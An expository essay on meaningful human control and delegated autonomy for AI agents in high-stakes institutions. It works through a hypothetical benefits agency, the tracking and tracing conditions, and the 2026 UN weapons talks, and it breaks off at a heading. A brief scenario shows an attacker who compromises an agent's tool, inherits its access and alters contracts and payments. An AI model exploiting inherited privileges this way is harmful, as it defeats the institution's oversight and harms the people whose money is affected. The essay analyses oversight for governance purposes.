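# Meaningful human control and delegated autonomy in high-stakes institutional AI

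## The four roles and what an institution delegates

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools or machines, whereas a simple chatbot only produces text. Hospitals, banks, public agencies and armed forces now let agents do things that once required a person. They often do this through delegated autonomy, in which the institution sets limits and the system acts within them without a person deciding each case. Meaningful human control is a standard for judging such arrangements. It requires, roughly, that the system respond to human reasons and that a person can fairly bear responsibility for what it does. Judging whether an institution meets this standard requires knowing who holds which role around the system and exactly what the institution has delegated. The common terms for these roles and for what is delegated ("operator", "autonomy", "in the loop",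 "responsibility") each have several meanings, and the differences start to matter when something goes wrong.

A hypothetical benefits agency, described here with illustrative numbers, pays income support and has bought an AI agent to review claims. The agent checks 2,000 claims a day against tax, employment and address records, and can suspend a payment when the records contradict the claim. On an ordinary day, it finds grounds to suspend 100 payments. A team of five monitors its work on a dashboard. By statute, only one official has the power to suspend a benefit.

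The company that built the agent and sold it to the agency is the provider. A different company, the model developer, trained the language model that the agent runs on. The agency is the deployer, the institution that uses the system under its own authority. The five people at the dashboard are operators, who run and watch the system while it works. The official is the decision-maker, the person with legal authority for the decision that the system makes or informs. In a hospital, the decision-maker would be a doctor, whose authority is professional. The claimant, whose money is at stake, holds none of these roles.

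One organisation can hold several of these roles. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator, gives the example of an organisation that develops and deploys its own agents, which makes it both provider and deployer. Under the definitions in the EU's AI Act, whose current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a public body that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider, even if it is the only user. If the benefits agency had hired a contractor to build the agent and launched it under the agency's name, the agency would be both provider and deployer. One person can also hold two roles, as when the official covers the dashboard and is both operator and decision-maker. If the provider runs the agent as a managed service, the operators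 may be the provider's employees.

The roles are worth keeping apart even then, because they carry different amounts of control over a particular decision. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." On her view, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, and an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision they can actually make. This is her opinion, not a rule of law, but it guards against the common error of blaming whoever was closest to the mistake.

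### Other meanings of "operator"

Statutes and AI companies' documents use "operator" in different senses from the one above. Article 3(8) of the AI Act applies the word to every regulated party in the supply chain: provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. Under that definition, the benefits agency and the company that sold it the agent are both operators, while the five people at the dashboard are only the deployer's staff.

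AI companies use the word "operator" differently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, reserves it for companies and individuals who access the model through its programming interface, typically to build products. Unlike the person at the dashboard, whose job is to watch the agent as it works, these operators often do not follow the model's conversations in real time. If the agency's agent ran on Claude, the provider would be the operator in Anthropic's sense.

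*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five rising levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The operator, the most hands-on user, does the planning and calls on the agent for help. The observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Nobody at the benefits agency is an operator on this scale; the team at the dashboard would be approvers or observers, depending on how the agency sets the system up. Others have adopted the scale, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk. OpenAI has also had a product called Operator, which is itself an agent. A contract clause such as "the operator must be able to halt the system" therefore refers to different people depending on who drafted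 it, so a careful drafter names the team.

### Autonomy and action-space

The agency has delegated two separate things, autonomy and action-space. Autonomy is how far a system chooses its own steps without human involvement. Action-space is the set of actions the system is technically able and permitted to take. IMDA ties action-space to the tools an agent can use and its permissions on them, such as whether it can only read a database or also write to it. It ties autonomy to the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement. IMDA uses a software engineering agent as its example, but the same distinction applies to the benefits agent.

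| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | *Software agent:* sees lists of files, needs approval to read one, cannot write or use the web. *Benefits agent:* sees a list of claims and asks before it opens one. | *Software agent:* browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step, by a fixed procedure, or both. *Benefits agent:* can suspend a payment, but only after the official signs. |
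| More autonomy | *Software agent:* searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, cannot write or reach external systems. *Benefits agent:* opens any claim or record and reports what it finds, but cannot touch a payment. | *Software agent:* browses, writes code, tests it and releases it independently. *Benefits agent:* investigates and suspends without asking anyone. |

Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "agency" to mean what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background, unwatched, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The reverse is true of an agent that has many tools but must stop to ask for feedback. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. On this view, a better model need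 not come with more autonomy, even if a vendor presents one as the automatic result of the other.

IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions as a factor in how bad a failure would be, and its autonomy as a factor in how likely one is. If the benefits agency removes the agent's power to suspend payments, the agent cannot directly stop anyone's income, however badly it reasons. If the agent keeps that power but needs a person's signature to use it, wrongful suspensions become less likely, provided the signer can catch them.

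An agent's action-space also tends to be wider than its job description. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts state that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits that access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took the actions. Similarly, if the benefits agent's account can edit claimants' bank details, that is in its action-space, although no instruction mentions it. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Suspending somebody's income is neither, so the benefits agency has gone beyond that advice however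 it supervises the agent.

The term "autonomy" is also ambiguous. Feng and colleagues define it by how little the user is involved, while IMDA also considers how much freedom the instructions leave the system. Suppose the benefits agent follows a fixed checklist of ten tests and suspends any claim that fails two of them, without asking anyone. It has almost no discretion and no supervision. It could sit in the "less autonomy" row of IMDA's grid, because following a fixed procedure is enough to qualify, but Feng and colleagues would place it near the top of their scale. An agency that describes its system as "low autonomy" could mean either that the system has little discretion or that a person is closely involved, so it should state separately how much the system chooses for itself and whether a person takes part.

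A rule that the agent may not suspend benefits without a signature looks like a limit on what it may do as much as on how independently it does it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy independently of permission, so an agent may have permission to take part in an action but lack the freedom to complete it alone. On the paper's scale, a benefits agent at level A1 could recommend a suspension but not carry it out. At A2 the agent itself suspends once a person has approved, at A3 it suspends by itself within set bounds, and at A4 it can also pass some of its authority to subordinate agents. The separation is not complete, because A1 bars the agent from causing any consequential effect, which is a limit on action-space. But the scale does distinguish A1 from A2, a difference the official may hardly notice because she signs at both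 levels. At A2 the software has a working connection to the payment system, which a fault or an attacker could use without her.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human involvement in terms of a loop. A person in the loop approves each action before it takes effect, and a person on the loop watches and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, the system runs without real-time human input or oversight. The terms are common in arguments about weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition under which a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.

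Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers a causal test that separates the first two roles more sharply than treating them as points on a scale. The test is whether the decision would still take effect if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop, however routine their signature has become. If it would, and the person has the power to prevent, change or override it, the person is on the loop.

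Suppose every suspension the benefits agent proposes waits in the official's queue until she signs it. She is in the loop. The agency, worried about backlogs, then adds a timer so that unsigned suspensions take effect after 24 hours. Her screen still has the same "approve" button, but suspensions no longer need her signature, so she has moved onto the loop without anyone announcing the change. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts Baum and Laux's distinction, describes the two roles as different in kind and places human oversight proper on the loop. This makes sense because an official whose signature helps produce the decision is part of what someone else should oversee.

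The label "human in the loop" also means little until someone specifies the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, warns that many people who use the phrase don't specify it. At the benefits agency, the official may be in the loop only for the 100 suspensions a day. The agency could then truthfully say it has a human in the loop, even though the other 1,900 claims, 95% of the total, pass without a signature. If the agent overlooks a fraud or an underpayment in one of those claims, the error stands unless an operator happens to look.

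Approval can also blur the roles. Many agents ask their users for consent as they work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this makes the user an overseer too. A caseworker who has to confirm the agent's steps while using it to clear a backlog is checking a tool she relies on to finish on time.

Almost all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a person in the loop is the present default, and many expected a move to people on the loop. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. A defence-surveillance case was the exception, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The interviews are decent evidence of what practitioners plan, but they don't show that the plan is safe.

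### Five things called responsibility

If the agent confuses two claimants who share a name and suspends the wrong one's payment for three weeks, the question "Who is responsible?" has at least five readings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, to show how easily such readings are confused. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, which is a duty. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causation. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible, which is also a claim about causation. The courts held him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

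Causation is the least demanding of these. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts as a cause any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the agent's false match, the provider's matching method and the agency's decision to let the agent suspend payments were each a cause of the suspension. Software can be a cause, just as a storm can, and identifying a cause does not by itself assign blame.

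A duty attaches to a role and exists before anything goes wrong. It may be a simple task, a moral duty or a legal one, and statutes fix some of the duties of providers and deployers. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have only tasks, since it is neither a legal person nor, on their view, a moral agent. *What's my role?* (2024) lists three ordinary problems with duties: nobody assigns the duty, two parties both hold it, or nobody tells the party that holds it about it. If the provider assumed that the agency would screen for shared names, and the agency assumed that the provider had already done so, nobody held that duty.

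Blame requires more. On Porter and colleagues' account, a person is blameworthy only if they were a cause of the harm, could in practice have chosen not to be, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or a general standard of care. An operator who saw and dismissed a warning about the shared name probably meets all of these conditions, but one whose dashboard never displayed the name does not, even though watching was her job. Sometimes no one meets them all, yet it seems that someone should answer for the harm, and philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

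Someone may owe an explanation even when they are not to blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener argues that the driver still owes the family an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that he had an obligation to guard against. Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not recognise this as genuine moral responsibility. Shoemaker, for instance, denies that the driver is answerable, since the accident does not reflect on the quality of his judgement. The benefits agency's duty to explain does not depend on resolving that dispute. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, treat public agents' duty to explain their actions to a public forum as a form of accountability distinct from blame, so a claimant can ask why her payment stopped whether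 or not anyone was careless.

The law can require compensation from a party who did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, a party can be liable even if it proves that it took due care. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs of an employee. *What's my role?* accordingly allows that a party can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm, whereas Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two positions are compatible if the law can hold one party liable for harm that another caused, as it does when an employer is liable for harm caused by an employee. The agency might then owe the claimant money for a careless operator's mistake even if its managers had done everything right. It would owe her the reasons for the suspension even if the operator had also done everything right.

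## The standard: when human control is meaningful

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, as diplomats were starting to discuss weapons that select their own targets. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the group's principle that humans, not computers, should ultimately control the relevant decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Part of the phrase's appeal was the word "meaningful", because almost every weapon has a human somewhere near it and the word directs attention to whether that person's involvement is good enough to count.

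The US military refers to human judgment instead of control. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon. The difference between judgment and control matters because a commander can exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. A commander who studies a defensive gun, decides that it suits the stretch of sea ahead and switches it on has exercised judgment, even if nobody then decides on any individual shot. Whether she has control depends on what she could foresee and what she can still stop. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum, although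 the directive's separate rules on testing and senior review do constrain designers.

### The weapons talks in late 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the treaty's expert group, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which takes a noun from each camp and leaves out "meaningful". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out alone. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person, and it should either disable itself or allow someone to deactivate it in time. These measures all carry over quite easily to a benefits agency, which could limit the kinds of claim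 the agent handles, cap the suspensions it can make in a day, and stop it rewriting its own criteria.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said that the report still required control and human judgment, and that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. But the text had become weaker. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and the final version lost its references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In a working paper from the month before, the International Committee of the Red Cross had linked the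 last four to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks (ICRC, 2026).

States also disagree about what the surviving clause means. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye said that the clause creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Campaigners have noticed the change in vocabulary. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a September side event whose title includes "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The wording may matter less than the measures, however. *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024), by Article 36, the group that introduced the phrase, called an earlier draft a good summary of the key obligations needed to preserve meaningful human control.

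The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A majority of countries supported a binding agreement, but some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts may still recommend a binding protocol under the new mandate (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). No weapons treaty yet defines meaningful human control, and the most developed definition comes from philosophy.

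### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a theory that engineers and policy-makers could turn into design requirements. They began with the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked in 1998 what kind of control makes a person morally responsible for an ordinary action. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. This view suits a theory of delegation because if responsibility depended on an uncaused power that only humans have, delegating any decision to a machine would seem to destroy responsibility for it.

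Fischer and Ravizza's answer is "guidance control", which has two parts. The first is that the process leading to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons: across a broad enough range of situations, it must recognise strong reasons for or against acting and adjust the action to them. A person with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help, accept that she ought to go out, and stay indoors anyway. Her reasons do not affect her behaviour, so she lacks guidance control over staying inside. The test concerns what the process would do in other circumstances, so one good or bad result does not show whether someone has guidance control.

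The process must also be the person's own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and she must base these beliefs on evidence. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin does own that random process and is responsible for the outcome.

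Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the process beyond one person's mind. If an institution acts through a machine, the machine is part of the mechanism by which people in that institution decide and act, so the same two questions apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures. These questions lead to the tracking condition and the tracing condition, both of which are necessary for meaningful human control.

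### Tracking: response to reasons and facts

Under the tracking condition, the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the result. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A viewer might see Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, turn off the television and conclude that Federer has won. Federer did win this year, but rain had interrupted the match and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. The viewer's belief is true and looks justified, yet he would have held it even if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore adds conditions for knowledge that concern what a person would believe if the facts were different.

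For a detection system and some fact P, there are two:

- If P were false, the system would not report P.
- If P were true, the system would report P.

For the benefits agent, P might be "this claimant has a job she has not declared". An agent that matches people by name alone can be right about a hundred claimants and still fail the first condition, because it would report a job for anyone who shared a name with an employed person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and sorted new pictures without error. The program relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

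Tracking requires a system to get the facts right, act on them as the relevant people's moral reasons require, and change its behaviour if those reasons change. An agent could correctly establish that a claimant has not been at her registered address for six weeks and still fail by holding the absence against her, if she was in hospital and the agency's rules protect people in hospital. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow probabilistic systems and suggest a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond, which can vary with the setting. They would expect a care robot to respond more closely to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

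### Tracing: a person who understands and answers

Under the tracing condition, what the system does must lead back to at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

This person does not have to be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a pilot ought to check before flying whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let her do what she may have to do. If she skips the check, she may be responsible for a later crash that she could no longer prevent. With complex machines, responsibility can also trace back to other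 people. The pilot relies on engineers and inspectors, and if they did their work badly and she could not have known, they are responsible instead. Designers therefore have a duty to make checks like the pilot's possible.

The hardest part of the condition is that one person must meet both requirements at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The group as a whole has the necessary knowledge, but no individual satisfies tracing. This creates a responsibility gap even though nobody has bad intentions.

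### Why a button can fail and an autonomous system can pass

The weapons analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre imagined a person whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". This person is in the loop on the causal test from the previous section, since nothing happens unless they press. But if a child walks into the target area and the sensor misses it, the light still comes on and the person still presses the button. They have neither the information to notice the child nor the time to act on it, so their presence does not make the outcome more responsive to reasons. If they also don't know what turns the light on, the weapon's behaviour does not trace to them either. Somebody else, perhaps the commander who chose where to deploy the weapon, might still satisfy both conditions, but the person at the button contributes to neither.

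Scholars disagree about whether control requires someone to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Asaro, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, says it does. Roorda argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures can be enough, because a commander who follows them will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in space or time, but they doubt that following a procedure guarantees understanding. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether an enemy could tamper with it. A general can follow the procedure without being able to assess any of these things.

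So the account permits a high degree of autonomy, but only under demanding conditions. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of the time would not meet these conditions if left to start attacks in an unstructured environment. They also suggested that designers could simplify a machine's surroundings instead of making the machine more capable. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists out.

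Suppose the benefits agency's agent automatically restores a payment when an employer corrects a mistaken record, without anyone's signature. The relevant reason is simple, and the agent can check it. The head of payments knows that the worst likely result is a recoverable overpayment, for which she would answer. This part of the system has more autonomy than one that waits for an official's signature, but it may well be under better control if the official signs without reading.

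### Which reasons, and what a design team can check

The word "reasons" can be understood in different ways. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) ordered the reasons behind a machine's action from proximal to distal. For example, a self-driving car steers right because the driver intends to leave the highway (the most proximal reason), plans to go home, and wants to be rested and do well at work (the most distal). Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions and plans are not reasons in the sense that matters. He distinguishes a motivating reason, the consideration a person acts on, from a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason.

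Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons, since theories of individual responsibility depend on them. A manipulated person still acts on beliefs and desires, but she fails to respond to good reasons. Suppose managers at the benefits agency want to report savings, and the provider tunes the agent until it suspends enough people's payments. The agent then closely tracks the managers' motives. To be under meaningful human control, it would have to respond to facts such as a claimant being in hospital, which is a reason not to suspend her payment whether or not any manager cares about it.

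For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the relevant reasons may belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as to the person operating the system, so an agent that follows the benefits statute against an official's whim can be under control. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking can help settle who is responsible only if different people can have different reasons. This conflicts with moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, on which everyone has the same reasons. An agency probably does not need to resolve this conflict, provided that it records whose rule the agent is applying.

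*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2022) translates tracking and tracing into four properties for a design team. First, the system should have an explicit domain in which it may operate, with moral as well as technical limits, and should stay inside it. Engineers of self-driving cars already specify roads and weather this way. The agency would specify, for instance, that the agent handles no claim from a person in a refuge. Second, people and the system need compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. Otherwise the software might use "address not confirmed" to mean "no record found" while the official reads it as "claimant has moved". Third, a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, the system's actions should be explicitly linked to people who know that they are morally responsible for those actions.

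These properties describe the arrangement. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual overseer and set four conditions for her to be effective:

- **Power to change the outcome.** She can intervene in the system or its effects, and the intervention works.
- **Knowledge.** She has access to what she needs to know about the system, the case and her options.
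- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion, boredom or pressure may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions.** She actually aims to do what the role is for, and is not just trying to clear the queue.

The person with the button has the first and lacks the second. Experiments have repeatedly found that overseers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against the evidence. This bias can leave someone with all the right information but unable to use it independently. The two lists complement each other, because even an excellent overseer cannot correct errors that never reach her screen, and even a well-specified agent needs an overseer suited to the role.

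### Vagueness, measurement and controlled wrongdoing

Critics often complain that "meaningful" could mean anything, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly concede this. They accept that people still have to decide which reasons are relevant, whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough, and that people who disagree about morality will disagree about the answers. One reply is that law already works with standards, such as "reasonable care", that have to be specified for each trade. An agency's statute supplies many of the relevant reasons, and the agency can write down the rest. The objection is therefore a good one against a contract that only demands "meaningful human control", but much weaker against a document that lists the reasons and sets the threshold for responsiveness.

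Tracking is harder to measure because it concerns what the system would do if the facts were different, and a record of past accuracy does not show that, as the wolves and huskies example illustrates. But testers can change the facts themselves. Suppose the agency builds 200 pairs of claims, with the claims in each pair identical except for one fact that ought to change the result, and decides beforehand that the agent must get at least 90% of the pairs right. The agent responds correctly in 192 pairs, or 96%. With a sample of that size, the true rate for claims of this kind plausibly lies between about 92% and 98%, so the agent clears the threshold. However, all eight failures are among the ten pairs that involve claimants in refuges. The agency already marks protected addresses, so it can send those claims to caseworkers.

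This only partly answers the objection. Paired tests cover only the facts that testers think to vary, and someone must repeat them when the provider updates the model. They are still far better evidence than a provider's figure for how often the model agrees with past decisions.

Another objection is that a system can satisfy the whole standard and still do something terrible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this too. They describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what she wants, she understands it, and she is plainly to blame. They reply that meaningful human control is necessary for acceptable use but was not meant to be sufficient. Similarly, if a minister ordered the benefits agent to suspend benefits for everyone who missed a single letter, and the official understood the order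 and signed it, the policy could be cruel even though it was fully under human control.

The example is awkward for Veluwenkamp's version, because a weapon that carries out an unlawful attack does not seem to track good reasons. Perhaps the best answer is to return to Fischer and Ravizza, who treat responsiveness as a capacity. The commander and her weapon together had this capacity, because she was able to recognise the reasons against the attack and hold fire. She is culpable because she attacked anyway. Either way, an institution has to judge separately whether a policy is right and whether the institution controls the system that carries it out.

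### Seven tests for the benefits agency

The accounts reduce to seven yes-or-no questions. A single "no" means control over the suspensions is not good enough, and "we don't know" counts as "no" because the system's responsiveness must be demonstrable.

Two hypothetical versions of the agency use the same agent, and in both the official is in the loop for all 100 suspensions a day. The numbers are again illustrative.

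| Test | Agency that passes | Agency that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agency written down which facts count for and against suspension, and which claims the agent must leave alone? | Yes. It lists the grounds, protects people in hospital and excludes protected addresses. | No. The agent's instructions are to find "inconsistent" claims. |
| Does the agent's proposal change when a relevant fact changes, at a rate fixed beforehand? | Yes. Without the refuge cases, it responds correctly in all 190 remaining pairs. | Unknown. The provider reports 97% agreement with past decisions. |
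| Does one person both understand the agent's limits and accept that she answers for its suspensions? | Yes. The official helped to test the agent and knows where it fails. | No. The engineers know that it cannot recognise a hospital stay. The official thinks it can. |
| Can she stop a suspension before it takes effect? | Yes. | Yes. |
| Does she see the facts she needs, with time to weigh them? | Yes. She sees the conflicting records and has four minutes per case. | No. She sees a name, a score and a red light, and has 30 seconds per case. |
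| Can she act on her own judgement? | Yes. She takes breaks and has no target for suspensions. | No. Her manager counts each refusal against her. |
| Is she trying to catch wrongful suspensions? | Yes. | Yes. |

The failing agency passes two of the seven tests because its official is conscientious and has real legal power. Adding a second signature would not fix the other five failures, because the second official would have the same screen and the same 30 seconds. The agency needs to find out what the agent responds to and share the engineers' knowledge with the person who signs.

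The agency that passes is closer to failing than the table shows. Its official spends four minutes on each of 100 cases a day, which takes 400 of her 480 working minutes. If the agent proposed 130 suspensions a day, she would need 520 minutes, and the agency would fail the fifth test even though nobody had changed the software.

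## Deciding how much to delegate

An agency whose official has run out of time can hire a second official, have the agent check fewer claims, or let the agent decide more of them alone. Whether the last option is defensible depends partly on how often the agent and the official make mistakes, which the agency can measure. It also depends on whether claimants are entitled to a human decision even when a human decides no better than the agent, which the agency can't settle by measurement.

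### The case for a human decision

Even when people are less accurate than software overall, they can catch errors it misses because they have different information. An official may know, for example, that the local hospital reports its admissions a week late. Software also repeats its mistakes. If an agent misapplies the rule on hospital stays, every claimant in hospital can lose money on the same day, whereas a caseworker who misunderstands the rule affects only some of her own claimants until a colleague notices. A person who sees the agent's cases has a chance of noticing the pattern.

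Another argument is that people owe certain decisions to one another, however accurate the software is. Someone who loses her income, her child or her liberty can reasonably want the decision to come from a person who understands what such a loss is like and who could have chosen mercy. But few would insist that a person decide whether to restore a payment after an employer corrects a typing error, and an official who signs after 30 seconds hardly gives a claimant the attention she is owed on this view. If the argument is right, it supports having people make a small number of decisions carefully, but gives little reason to require routine signatures.

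Contestability is the ability of the person affected to challenge a decision before someone who can change it. That person needs reasons they can understand, time to reply, and a reviewer who is free to disagree with the software. A good appeals process can provide all this after an automated decision, so contestability does not always require a human to be involved from the start. It does require one when the harm would occur before the appeal is decided. For example, a tenant who is evicted in the third week of a suspension gains little from winning an appeal three weeks later.

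How much to delegate also depends on whether the institution can still answer for what it does. A legislature or a court can question an official, who has to be able to explain the decision. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears a world in which nobody understands finance or politics any more. A benefits agency could reach that point on a small scale within a few years if none of its remaining staff had ever decided a claim by hand, because nobody could then tell whether the agent decided claims well. IMDA treats this loss of "tradecraft" as a threat to business continuity. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, notes that airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, partly by encouraging pilots to fly by hand now and then.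 It also warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of it.

### The case for delegation

The accuracy argument has become much stronger. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist physicians on the same simulated cases. Each case began with a patient's first complaint, and the system or physician had to ask questions and order tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time and the physicians 36.1%, although the physicians could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency-department cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. The system's tests cost an estimated one-third to one-half as much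 as the physicians' tests.

The simulation left out much of what clinicians do. A separate AI program, the "gatekeeper agent", stood in for the patient and answered from the case record, so nobody had to draw symptoms out of a frightened patient or notice what a patient avoided saying. Other clinicians had already assembled the record. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the simulator could generate an answer when the record had none. The emergency cases included only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excluded those who went straight to intensive care. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so the remaining records may also contain wrong reference diagnoses. Nobody received treatment, so the study cannot show whether patients would have done better. Microsoft plans another study at a Boston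 hospital, in which patients will interact with the system directly.

Because of these omissions, a hospital cannot take 16.8% as the system's error rate on its own wards, although they do not explain away the gap of 47 percentage points between the system and doctors on the same files. A benefits agency that tests its agent on closed claims has a similar problem, because a caseworker has already chased up missing documents such as payslips.

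Speed also matters to the people waiting for a decision. If a caseworker took 20 minutes to check each claim, a team of five would need almost 17 working days to check what the agent processes in one day. A claimant whose payments were suspended by mistake would spend that time without money. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, but an agent that works faster also makes its mistakes faster.

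Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. Two caseworkers may treat identical claims differently, whereas a fixed program applies one rule to everyone. Language models fall somewhere in between. In November 2026, Google researchers tested 18 of them on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The questions came in families of four close variants, and the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

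Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also chose questions that models had previously got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an agent that reads scanned payslips could make the same kind of error. The same arithmetic applies to anyone the system assesses repeatedly. If an agent checks each claim once a month and is wrong about 2% of them, a claimant has about a 22% chance of at least one mistake in a year, assuming that the mistakes are independent. If the same claims tend to go wrong each month, fewer claimants are affected, but those claimants are affected repeatedly.

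### Adding a person can make results worse

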